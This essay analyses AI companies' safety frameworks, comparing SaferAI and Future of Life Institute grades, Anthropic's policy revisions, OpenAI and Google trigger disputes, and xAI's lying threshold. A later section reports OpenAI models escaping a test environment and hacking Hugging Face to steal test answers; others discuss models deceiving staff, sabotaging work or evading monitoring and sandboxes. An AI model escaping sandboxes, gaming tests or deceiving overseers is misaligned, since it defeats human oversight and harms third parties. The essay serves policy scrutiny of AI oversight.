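None of SaferAI's 65 criteria covers whether a company could carry out its controls today. The closest one, on plans for assurance processes, calls for a company to acknowledge any shortfall in its current processes and give technical milestones for closing it. Under the other criteria, a promise to reverse-engineer 95% of a model's components would probably score well for its precise threshold and lose marks only for lack of evidence.

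An older rubric deals with this better. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, when only four companies had published a framework. Two of the criteria are feasibility (how difficult the commitments are to meet) and credibility (how likely the framework would be to keep risk acceptable if the company adhered to it). An impossible control could earn an F for feasibility and an A for credibility. The two grades might cancel out in a single weighted total, but the rubric's sample report card shows all seven grades side by side.

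Credibility in this sense does not depend on what other companies do. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. By that standard, SaferAI's 54% for combined best practice would be little evidence of safety, because every company could fall short in the same area.

The rubric's weakness is its heavy reliance on judgment. A framework gets a D if the effort behind it is "not commensurate with the stakes", an E if it is clearly not commensurate, and an F if it is far from commensurate. Two careful graders could easily disagree by a tier, and Alaga and colleagues concede that the tiers may be hard to tell apart and the scores inconsistent. They suggest three ways of applying the rubric: a survey of outside researchers, a Delphi study (in which graders discuss their reasons and can then revise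 their grades), or an audit. An audit seems much the best way to grade feasibility, because the auditor would see confidential information and could ask the engineers. The paper contains only sample grades, for five unnamed frameworks. The feasibility grades run from D to F, but they illustrate the format and are not findings about any company.

### Why the rankings differ

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to give AI companies letter grades. For its Summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, though not every reviewer graded every subject. For safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's four headings and drew on its evidence, but the reviewers decided the grades. Five companies appear in both the index and SaferAI's assessment.

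| Company | SaferAI total (2025 texts) | Institute's grade for framework | Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings of frameworks are the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI scored one point apart, change places. The agreement between the rankings is only weak confirmation because the reviewers worked partly from SaferAI's evidence.

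The level of the grades differs much more. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, which would be a fail at most American universities, while the institute gave it a B-. SaferAI reserves 100% for the highest possible standard, whereas the institute averaged grades its reviewers gave on the American university scale. Neither scale specifies the grade at which a framework would keep risk within some stated limit, so there is no way to convert one into the other or to say which is too harsh.

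The reviewers could also weigh the four headings as they liked. One who cared most about pausing could mark a company down heavily for dropping its commitment to pause, whereas that commitment is worth at most 3.25 points in SaferAI's formula. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" after several companies weakened their pledges to pause, but Anthropic's framework still scored highest. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the weakened pledges affected them.

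Some differences come from which companies each study covers. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third in SaferAI's study but is not in the index, because the institute selects companies mainly by how capable their models are. The index does include four companies that had not published a framework, so SaferAI would have had no text to mark for them. Mistral and DeepSeek got an F for this part, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. The institute explains that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulation they operate under.

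Each of the five companies in the table got a grade for its framework at least as high as its overall grade. The gap is widest for xAI, which got a D for its framework and an F overall. In its recommendations to xAI, the institute notes that no procedure connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### Limits of marking a document

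A low mark can mean that a company disclosed little. xAI scored 0% for its security measures because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", so the mark doesn't show how good its security is. Stelling and colleagues accept this limitation, but see little reason for companies to withhold plans that aren't sensitive. They also suspect, reasonably but without offering data, that a safety team too weak to get good commitments into the public text may have little influence over risk decisions.

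High marks can also mislead. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing the results of its model evaluations, but xAI then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. A company may also keep its promise and achieve little. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for how often it evaluates its models because it specifies every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but a company could keep to that schedule with a test that detects nothing.

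SaferAI also discloses that it contributed to one of the frameworks it graded, G42's, which came third, a few points ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. This could have raised G42's score even if the graders were impartial, because a company that takes advice from SaferAI will tend to write a framework that scores well on SaferAI's criteria. G42 scored higher than every other company on three criteria, including the one for a management risk committee, where it got 90% and the next best company got 25%. Without G42, the mark for combined best practice would fall from 54% to about 52%.

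## Controls that the company cannot carry out

Companies fail to carry out controls for four main reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. If an auditor labels all of these controls "infeasible", readers cannot tell which remedy applies.

| Reason | What could remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to do it | Research | Proving that a model is not deceiving its developer |
| The company lacks the power to do it alone | Help from governments or other companies | Checking staff against secret intelligence files |
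| The company will not bear the cost | More money, more time or a stronger incentive | Halting training for a year to rebuild security |
| Another duty forbids it | A ruling on which duty comes first | Publishing test results that export law keeps secret |

A control that a company finds too expensive is still feasible, but it belongs in the table because companies seldom admit that cost is the reason. It is hard to tell from a policy document whether a company can't implement a control at all or can't do so without falling behind competitors, and much of the dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is about which of the two Anthropic means.

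Some cases are easy to classify. The first version of that policy, from September 2023, called for tests with a safety margin, so that a model trained with six times the effective computing power would still fall short of the danger. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that existing techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. The second version called only for informal estimates.

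### The safety levels that Anthropic left blank

Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined", according to the announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. Anthropic also expected that some of the later safeguards, such as stopping a foreign state from misusing its models, would be difficult or impossible for one company to implement. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

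So the company had promised to install safeguards that it had not written down and suspected it could not provide alone. Early versions of the policy set deadlines that would have forced it to be more specific. One required Anthropic to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company dropped this commitment in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels.

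ASL-3 did prove achievable. Anthropic activated it in May 2025, with filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says that the cost to the company was reasonable. But that same month it narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, excluding all sophisticated insiders rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger was large numbers of people getting past the filters, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. The argument is sensible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a change like this corrects a control or weakens it so that the company can meet it.

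### What RAND meant by "currently not possible"

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is Anthropic's best evidence that the higher security levels might be unachievable. It defines five levels by the attacker that each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 criminal gangs, SL4 the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and SL5 those agencies' top-priority operations. To steal a file that is a top priority, an agency can recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery.

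RAND's proposals for SL5 include completely isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that would let people use a model without exposing its weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Two of the four reasons apply: some of the technology did not exist, and a private company does not have a state's intelligence about who is attacking it.

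However, SL5 is a level above the one that Anthropic would have had to reach next under the promise it was giving up. The recommendations in version 3.0 call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and GovAI equates SL4 with the ASL-4 security standard in the old policy. The announcement gives no evidence about SL4 comparable to RAND's remark about SL5.

Holden Karnofsky wrote about if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment before joining Anthropic in 2025 and leading the work on version 3.0. He has given a more direct reason. Anthropic's leaders thought that its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers by then except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic could have kept its promise by pausing, but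 Karnofsky thought that would be a mistake.

### What version 3.0 promises instead

Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These are three of the four thresholds, in simplified form:

| If AI can... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
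|---|---|---|
| help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| help capable teams make far worse weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, with security near SL4 |
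| dramatically speed up AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, assess the models' alignment and publish risk reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the models themselves, with security near SL4 |

The right-hand column mixes measures that one company cannot carry out alone with measures that Anthropic would rather not promise. For the third threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends internal controls that even a developer's chief executive could not get around, which a company can adopt without a treaty. GovAI similarly points out that Anthropic could have made less demanding promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above some level of capability.

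The plans come with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress publicly. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both are fairly easy to meet. For example, a company can launch a project that never produces results.

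Anthropic later set a harder goal, which was to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that would match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic said it was only moderately confident. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic reported a specific result and stated the test, but it also did the grading.

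Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. It also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases the policy doesn't cover. This is an aspirational control, because it is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly breach a promise to strongly consider something.

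### The argument for giving up the old promise

Put together from the policy and the announcement, Anthropic's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do, so one careful company cannot make the world safe.
2. The safeguards for the higher levels are very hard, and perhaps impossible, for one company to put in place.
3. A company that kept its old promise would therefore have to pause while others carried on.
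4. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.
5. A pause would be unlikely to bring governments or rivals along, because the evidence of danger is ambiguous and the politics favor growth.
6. A company should therefore promise what it can do alone, recommend the rest, and report the gap.

The first premise is plainly true. The second is true of SL5, but at lower security levels it is mostly a matter of cost. Much of the argument depends on the fourth, which is a forecast. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it. Whether a pause would do more harm than good depends on how long it lasts, how far behind other developers are, and how much safety research needs a frontier model. Anthropic does not estimate any of these.

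Any company can also invoke the fourth premise. If five companies each believe that the other four will carry on regardless, each can truthfully report that its own pause would achieve little, and all five will continue. Anthropic tries to deal with this by promising to delay either when it has a clear lead or when it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make a strong case for safety that Anthropic cannot yet match. Karnofsky expects these promises to have little effect, good or bad. He doubts that the race is a coordination problem, because some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

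GovAI considers three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI prefers the last because it considers the collective action problem real and thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not follow. The list leaves out a fourth option, a promise to delay for a limited time. A company that could not sustain a three-year pause might still commit to pausing for three months while it improved its security and made its case to the government.

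### Was the missing safeguard supposed to stop the company?

Many critics thought Anthropic had misunderstood its own policy. The old commitment had the form "no dangerous model without adequate safeguards", which a company can always meet by not building the model. Similarly, a ferry company that can't find a licensed captain can still follow the licensing rule by keeping its boat in port, so it would be odd to call the rule infeasible. On this view, the policy was working as intended when nobody could build adequate safeguards, because it then required the company to stop.

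I think this is right about the logic, but it proves less than it seems to.

Anthropic's old policy also had an escape clause that let the company proceed without the required controls if competitors were already doing so. According to GovAI, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it was enough that a less careful rival was close to the same capability threshold. GovAI had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

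Even a doubtful promise had some force, though. GovAI points out that releasing a model in breach of it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas publishing a risk report that justifies release despite an unacceptable danger would attract much less attention. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to hold back such a model. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that leaves open whether to release it.

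Another objection is that Anthropic judges its own arguments. Version 3.0 relies on "strong arguments" that the risk is low instead of lists of safeguards, and Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgment on each risk report. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if the report covered models past the AI research threshold and left out important information. GovAI called this Anthropic "grading its own homework". Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review. METR has already reviewed parts of the August 2026 report with access to a private version, which goes further than the policy requires.

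### Pressure to find that a model is harmless

Karnofsky's account of the old policy is the best argument for changing it. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, done little for the public. He describes feeling enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure removed.

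He is not a neutral witness, because he was defending a change he had pushed for. But an employee has little to gain by admitting that his company's risk assessments were under strain, which makes his account more believable. It also suggests that an infeasible control can distort the measurement that triggers it, because the people doing the measuring know what a positive result would mean. Nobody could find this distortion by reading the policy.

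Anthropic could have relieved that pressure without removing the consequence, by letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky would presumably reply that the pause was a bad idea no matter who called it.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have called for security against state-level thieves. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it used the escape clause. Under version 3.4, the finding calls for the research, logging and reporting in the company's own plan.

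This fits Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would be easier once the consequences were smaller, but it is weak evidence, because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose bad news. Five days before the change, METR had already found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

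### Six weeks, alone

On 30 November, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). No incident had forced the delay, so it bears directly on whether a company can slow down by itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

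Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The company kept smaller research projects going, which will make up some of the lost time. The delay does not seem to have frightened investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost, but it does not support the idea that any delay is ruinous.

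The six-week delay is far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind, so it doesn't refute him, but it does show that Anthropic had options between a full stop and no commitment. Anthropic could write a delay of this length into its policy, and an auditor could check it. No clause required this delay or would require another. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is unlikely to apply if its rivals are as close behind as Amodei believes.

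Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want a pause. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, so he evidently thinks Anthropic could stop.

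### Datasets "free of errors"

Legislators write impossible controls too. In April 2021, the European Commission's draft of the AI Act required the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

No known technique can make a large dataset free of errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten test sets that researchers had widely used for years to compare models, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Some data also has no correct label, as when two doctors disagree about a scan. For a small dataset, the only obstacle is cost. A bank with 5,000 loan records, for example, could pay people to check each one. A demand for "complete" data also conflicts with European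 data protection law, which requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" in view of the system's purpose. This qualifier made the requirement possible to meet but removed most of its precision. If 4% of a provider's data is wrong, the provider can say that it did its best, and an inspector has no figure to check that claim against. The Act could have required each provider to state an acceptable error rate for its purpose, check a random sample against it, and correct the data if the sample failed. Providers could do all of that with existing methods.

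### Switching off a model that anyone can copy

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Developers of open models objected to early drafts, fearing that the duty would cover those copies. Legislators then limited it to models and derivatives that the developer controls.

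Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can take down its own copy and withdraw the license, but anyone who saved a copy can still run it. The developer cannot recall those copies or control the machines they run on, and a government could at best seize some of the machines. The amended duty was feasible, but for an open model it would have covered only the developer's own servers, and a dangerous user would run the model elsewhere.

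A developer can shut down every copy of a model until it publishes the weights, and it gives up that ability by choosing to publish. An auditor should therefore record the missing shutdown as the result of a decision, and look for a control on that decision. A useful one would require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, since users will be able to remove them, and to withhold the weights if the result exceeds a stated limit.

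### Why organisations write plans that cannot work

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied much older plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station on Long Island, and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents" because they described in confident detail how organisations would do things that nobody had ever done.

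When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the response barge was not ready and arrived many hours late. That was a failure of operation, but Clarke was more interested in the plan's design. Even a prompt response would probably have failed, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill that large in open water. On Long Island, the local authorities refused to take part in the evacuation plan, so the electricity company proposed to have its own employees direct the traffic, which it had no power to do.

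According to Clarke, organisations write these plans because they need to show regulators and the public that a danger is under control before they are allowed to run the risk. They base the plan on experience of the problem if they have any, and otherwise on something that looks similar, for example by treating a radiation leak like a hurricane. The planners often believe in the plan. The harm comes when a plan on paper persuades people to accept a hazard they would otherwise have refused.

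Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Dozens of laboratories follow biosafety level 4 practices every working day, but ASL-4 was not based on any established practice. The comparison made the upper ASLs look more settled than they were.

The oil companies' plans allowed tankers to sail, whereas Anthropic's old policy, read literally, would have required the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place. Anthropic also said publicly, before it had to meet its higher levels, that they might be impossible to meet. The organisations in Clarke's book were slow to make such admissions. If the old policy contained a fantasy, it was probably the pause more than the safeguards, since even sympathetic readers such as GovAI doubted that Anthropic would pause.

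Drawing on Clarke's work, an auditor can ask any company when anyone last carried out a control that the company has not yet used, and on what scale. Anthropic could cite systems it has run since May 2025 for the ASL-3 filters, but only a research project for security against a determined state.

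## Triggers and thresholds that cannot settle anything

A company may be able to carry out a control and still never have to, because nobody can tell whether a model has met the trigger. In 2025 and 2026, critics accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models that had triggered controls in the companies' own frameworks. The companies replied that the control did not apply, or that earlier tests already covered the model. Outsiders could not be sure who was right.

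### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need extra safeguards?

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model. These safeguards address the risk that the model deceives OpenAI's staff or sabotages their work while they use it.

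The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The dispute had legal weight because California had just begun to require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

OpenAI based its defense on the neighboring column of the same table, which describes the risk that a model could get around the company's monitoring and its sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). According to that column, the risk arises "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's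 wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both capabilities.

OpenAI's reading makes sense as risk management. A safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it, and a model that hacks well but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to take over the company's servers. The critics read the safeguards column as the list of duties, and this duty doesn't depend on the model's autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

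Two other passages in the framework support opposite answers to the question. The first lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that low autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, and that OpenAI would have to argue that a model has low autonomy in a written Safeguards Report to its internal Safety Advisory Group. If low autonomy cancelled the requirement, the claim would have little use, because High in cybersecurity is the only level in the table that requires misalignment safeguards.

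The other passage is the entry for long-range autonomy in a separate table of research topics. It lists a misalignment report on any model that is High in any category as a "potential response". Read alone, the entry would have covered the models that OpenAI had already been treating as High in biology, so it is probably meant for models that also have long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI's reading of the clause. On balance the critics' reading is better, but OpenAI's is plausible. The company could have avoided the argument by publishing its interpretation before it had a model that depended on it.

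### Different burdens of proof

On OpenAI's reading, the answer depends entirely on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI conceded it had no robust way to measure. It relied on the judgment of its own experts and on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in a test by the security firm Irregular that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.

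OpenAI used a different burden of proof for each half of its trigger. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had also asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, the safeguards would very likely have applied, even on its own reading of the trigger. The two capabilities overlap, because a model that can automate a whole cyber operation can presumably carry out a long series of actions without direction, and OpenAI said it could not rule out such automation.

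The answer mattered in practice because OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

### What happened to the disputed clause

OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but it does not appear to have published a reworded clause. Instead, in May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now designates as its framework under California law. The section on mitigations promises "appropriate safety mitigations" but ties no named safeguard to any level of capability. The Midas Project could hardly bring the same complaint under this text, because it contains no comparable duty to breach. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of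 its approach to the most serious risks.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident shows how quickly an exemption based on what a company's models cannot do can stop applying as the company builds new ones. It does not show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because the models involved were later and more capable.

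The incident raised a second question of wording, this time about Critical, the level above High. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the Hugging Face attack, but he allowed that "all severity levels" might require a deeper kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not give a specific answer when asked whether the models had met the threshold. The phrase "all severity levels" also appears in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May.

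For a later model, Astra, OpenAI went back to asking what it could rule out. In early August it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it had gathered more evidence and made the Critical designation definite.

The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards, so on a literal reading the company could end it by writing a document, although other parts of the framework require the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and let some work on Astra continue under tighter security. Whether that counts as halting "further development" is again a matter of interpretation. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases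 for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Better drafting would have prevented much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. It would have helped Anthropic less with biological risk, because no available test could clearly establish whether a model was above or below the threshold.

Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" when it replaced its policy in February 2026. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A model can answer hard questions about viruses and still be little help to a novice whose cultures keep dying. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly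 because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial ended.

Quick tests like these are informative mainly when a model fails them. A model that cannot answer the questions probably cannot guide someone through the work. OpenAI similarly treats strong results on its three hacking benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. Once every new model passes, the test cannot distinguish a model that has barely reached the threshold from one far beyond it.

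A slow trial has the opposite limitation. A developer can use it to show that its current model is dangerous, but rarely to show that it is safe. Suppose the trial takes a year. If novices with access to last year's model do much better than novices without it, this year's model would presumably help them at least as much. If last year's model made no difference, the company learns little about its newest one.

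Anthropic put the safeguards in place whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. This is a good rule for an auditor, because it is much easier to check whether the company has a convincing argument on file that the model is below the threshold than to check whether the model has crossed it. The rule worked for Anthropic's filters against weapons requests, which were practical to run. It is harder to follow when the safeguard is a long pause, because of the pressure on staff that Karnofsky described.

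Anthropic had also intended its thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act, but the rule did not achieve that either. As Anthropic admits, a company that installs a safeguard because it is unsure has only a weak case for asking everyone else to do the same.

### When does an update need new tests?

Some triggers set off an evaluation instead of a safeguard. In its framework, Google commits to evaluating a model update if it brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, quotes this commitment.

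On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

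The inference is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it. The previous version of Deep Think would also be a fairer baseline than the ordinary model, which a mode built for longer reasoning should beat even if nothing else has changed. Still, it is hard to define "material" in a way that excludes a score that more than doubles.

Google's first answer shows another gap in the trigger. A company can apply the trigger to the underlying model, in which case a new mode may not set it off, or to the product people use. Applying it to the product is safer, since users get whatever the whole product can do. OpenAI's framework is clearer because it covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as major new features, if they make the earlier reports out of date.

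Using "a material increase in performance" to decide when to test for danger is also somewhat circular. The performance that matters most is on dangerous tasks, and Google would have to run the tests to know whether that had increased. A trigger for testing therefore needs to use a proxy that the company will have anyway, such as a ten-point rise on a named public benchmark. A fixed schedule also works, and Naver's promise to evaluate every three months is easy to audit because it sets one.

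If Google ran the additional evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its commitment without publishing anything. An auditor could quickly check the timing from the dates on the test reports, but would still have no basis for deciding whether the next update was "material".

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI did publish a number, the sort of threshold that graders mostly found missing from company frameworks. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, it set a limit for deployment on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt puts it under pressure to lie. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time.

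A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

Gallagher calls the 49% an "honesty rate" but also says it is just below the threshold, and both can't be right. A model that is honest 49% of the time might lie in as many as 51% of its answers, which would put it over the limit. The figure fits her account only if it is the share of lies. The 71.9% must also be the share of lies, because xAI would have had no reason to claim an exemption for a model that lied 28% of the time. When scores are this close to the middle of the scale, a reader who mistakes the share of lies for an honesty rate will read a pass as a failure.

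Even with the direction corrected, 49% is too close to the limit to mean much. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true lying rate of 50% would score 49% or lower by chance in more than a quarter of attempts.

The larger problem is that the number is a poor measure of the risk it is supposed to control. Lying matters here because people may lose control of a model that deceives them. But a model that lied only about a flaw it had hidden in a piece of software would pass easily, while another might fail because it readily plays a dishonest salesman when a user asks it to, which is not very dangerous. xAI made the mismatch worse by exempting a coding model. Coding models increasingly act on their own, and Gallagher argues that the risk is greater for models that do.

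It is also unclear where the 50% limit came from. NASA suggests asking what would happen if a tolerance were doubled, which gives an odd result here because a 100% limit would permit a model that lied every time.

xAI's threshold was better in one respect than the clauses OpenAI and Google wrote. It was a number, so outsiders could see within days that a model had exceeded it, and xAI had to give a reason. xAI cited an exception for coding models. If it wanted that exception, it should have written it into the framework in August.

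### How many clean trials does a 1% limit need?

Suppose that a company promises its filter will let through fewer than 1% of weapons requests, and wants to show this by running a test in which nothing gets through. If the filter's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a filter that fails 1% of the time should have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

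0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 trials. A result of 100 clean trials would be much weaker evidence than it sounds, because a filter that failed 1% of the time would produce it in more than a third of attempts. A limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million, so direct testing is impractical for very rare failures.

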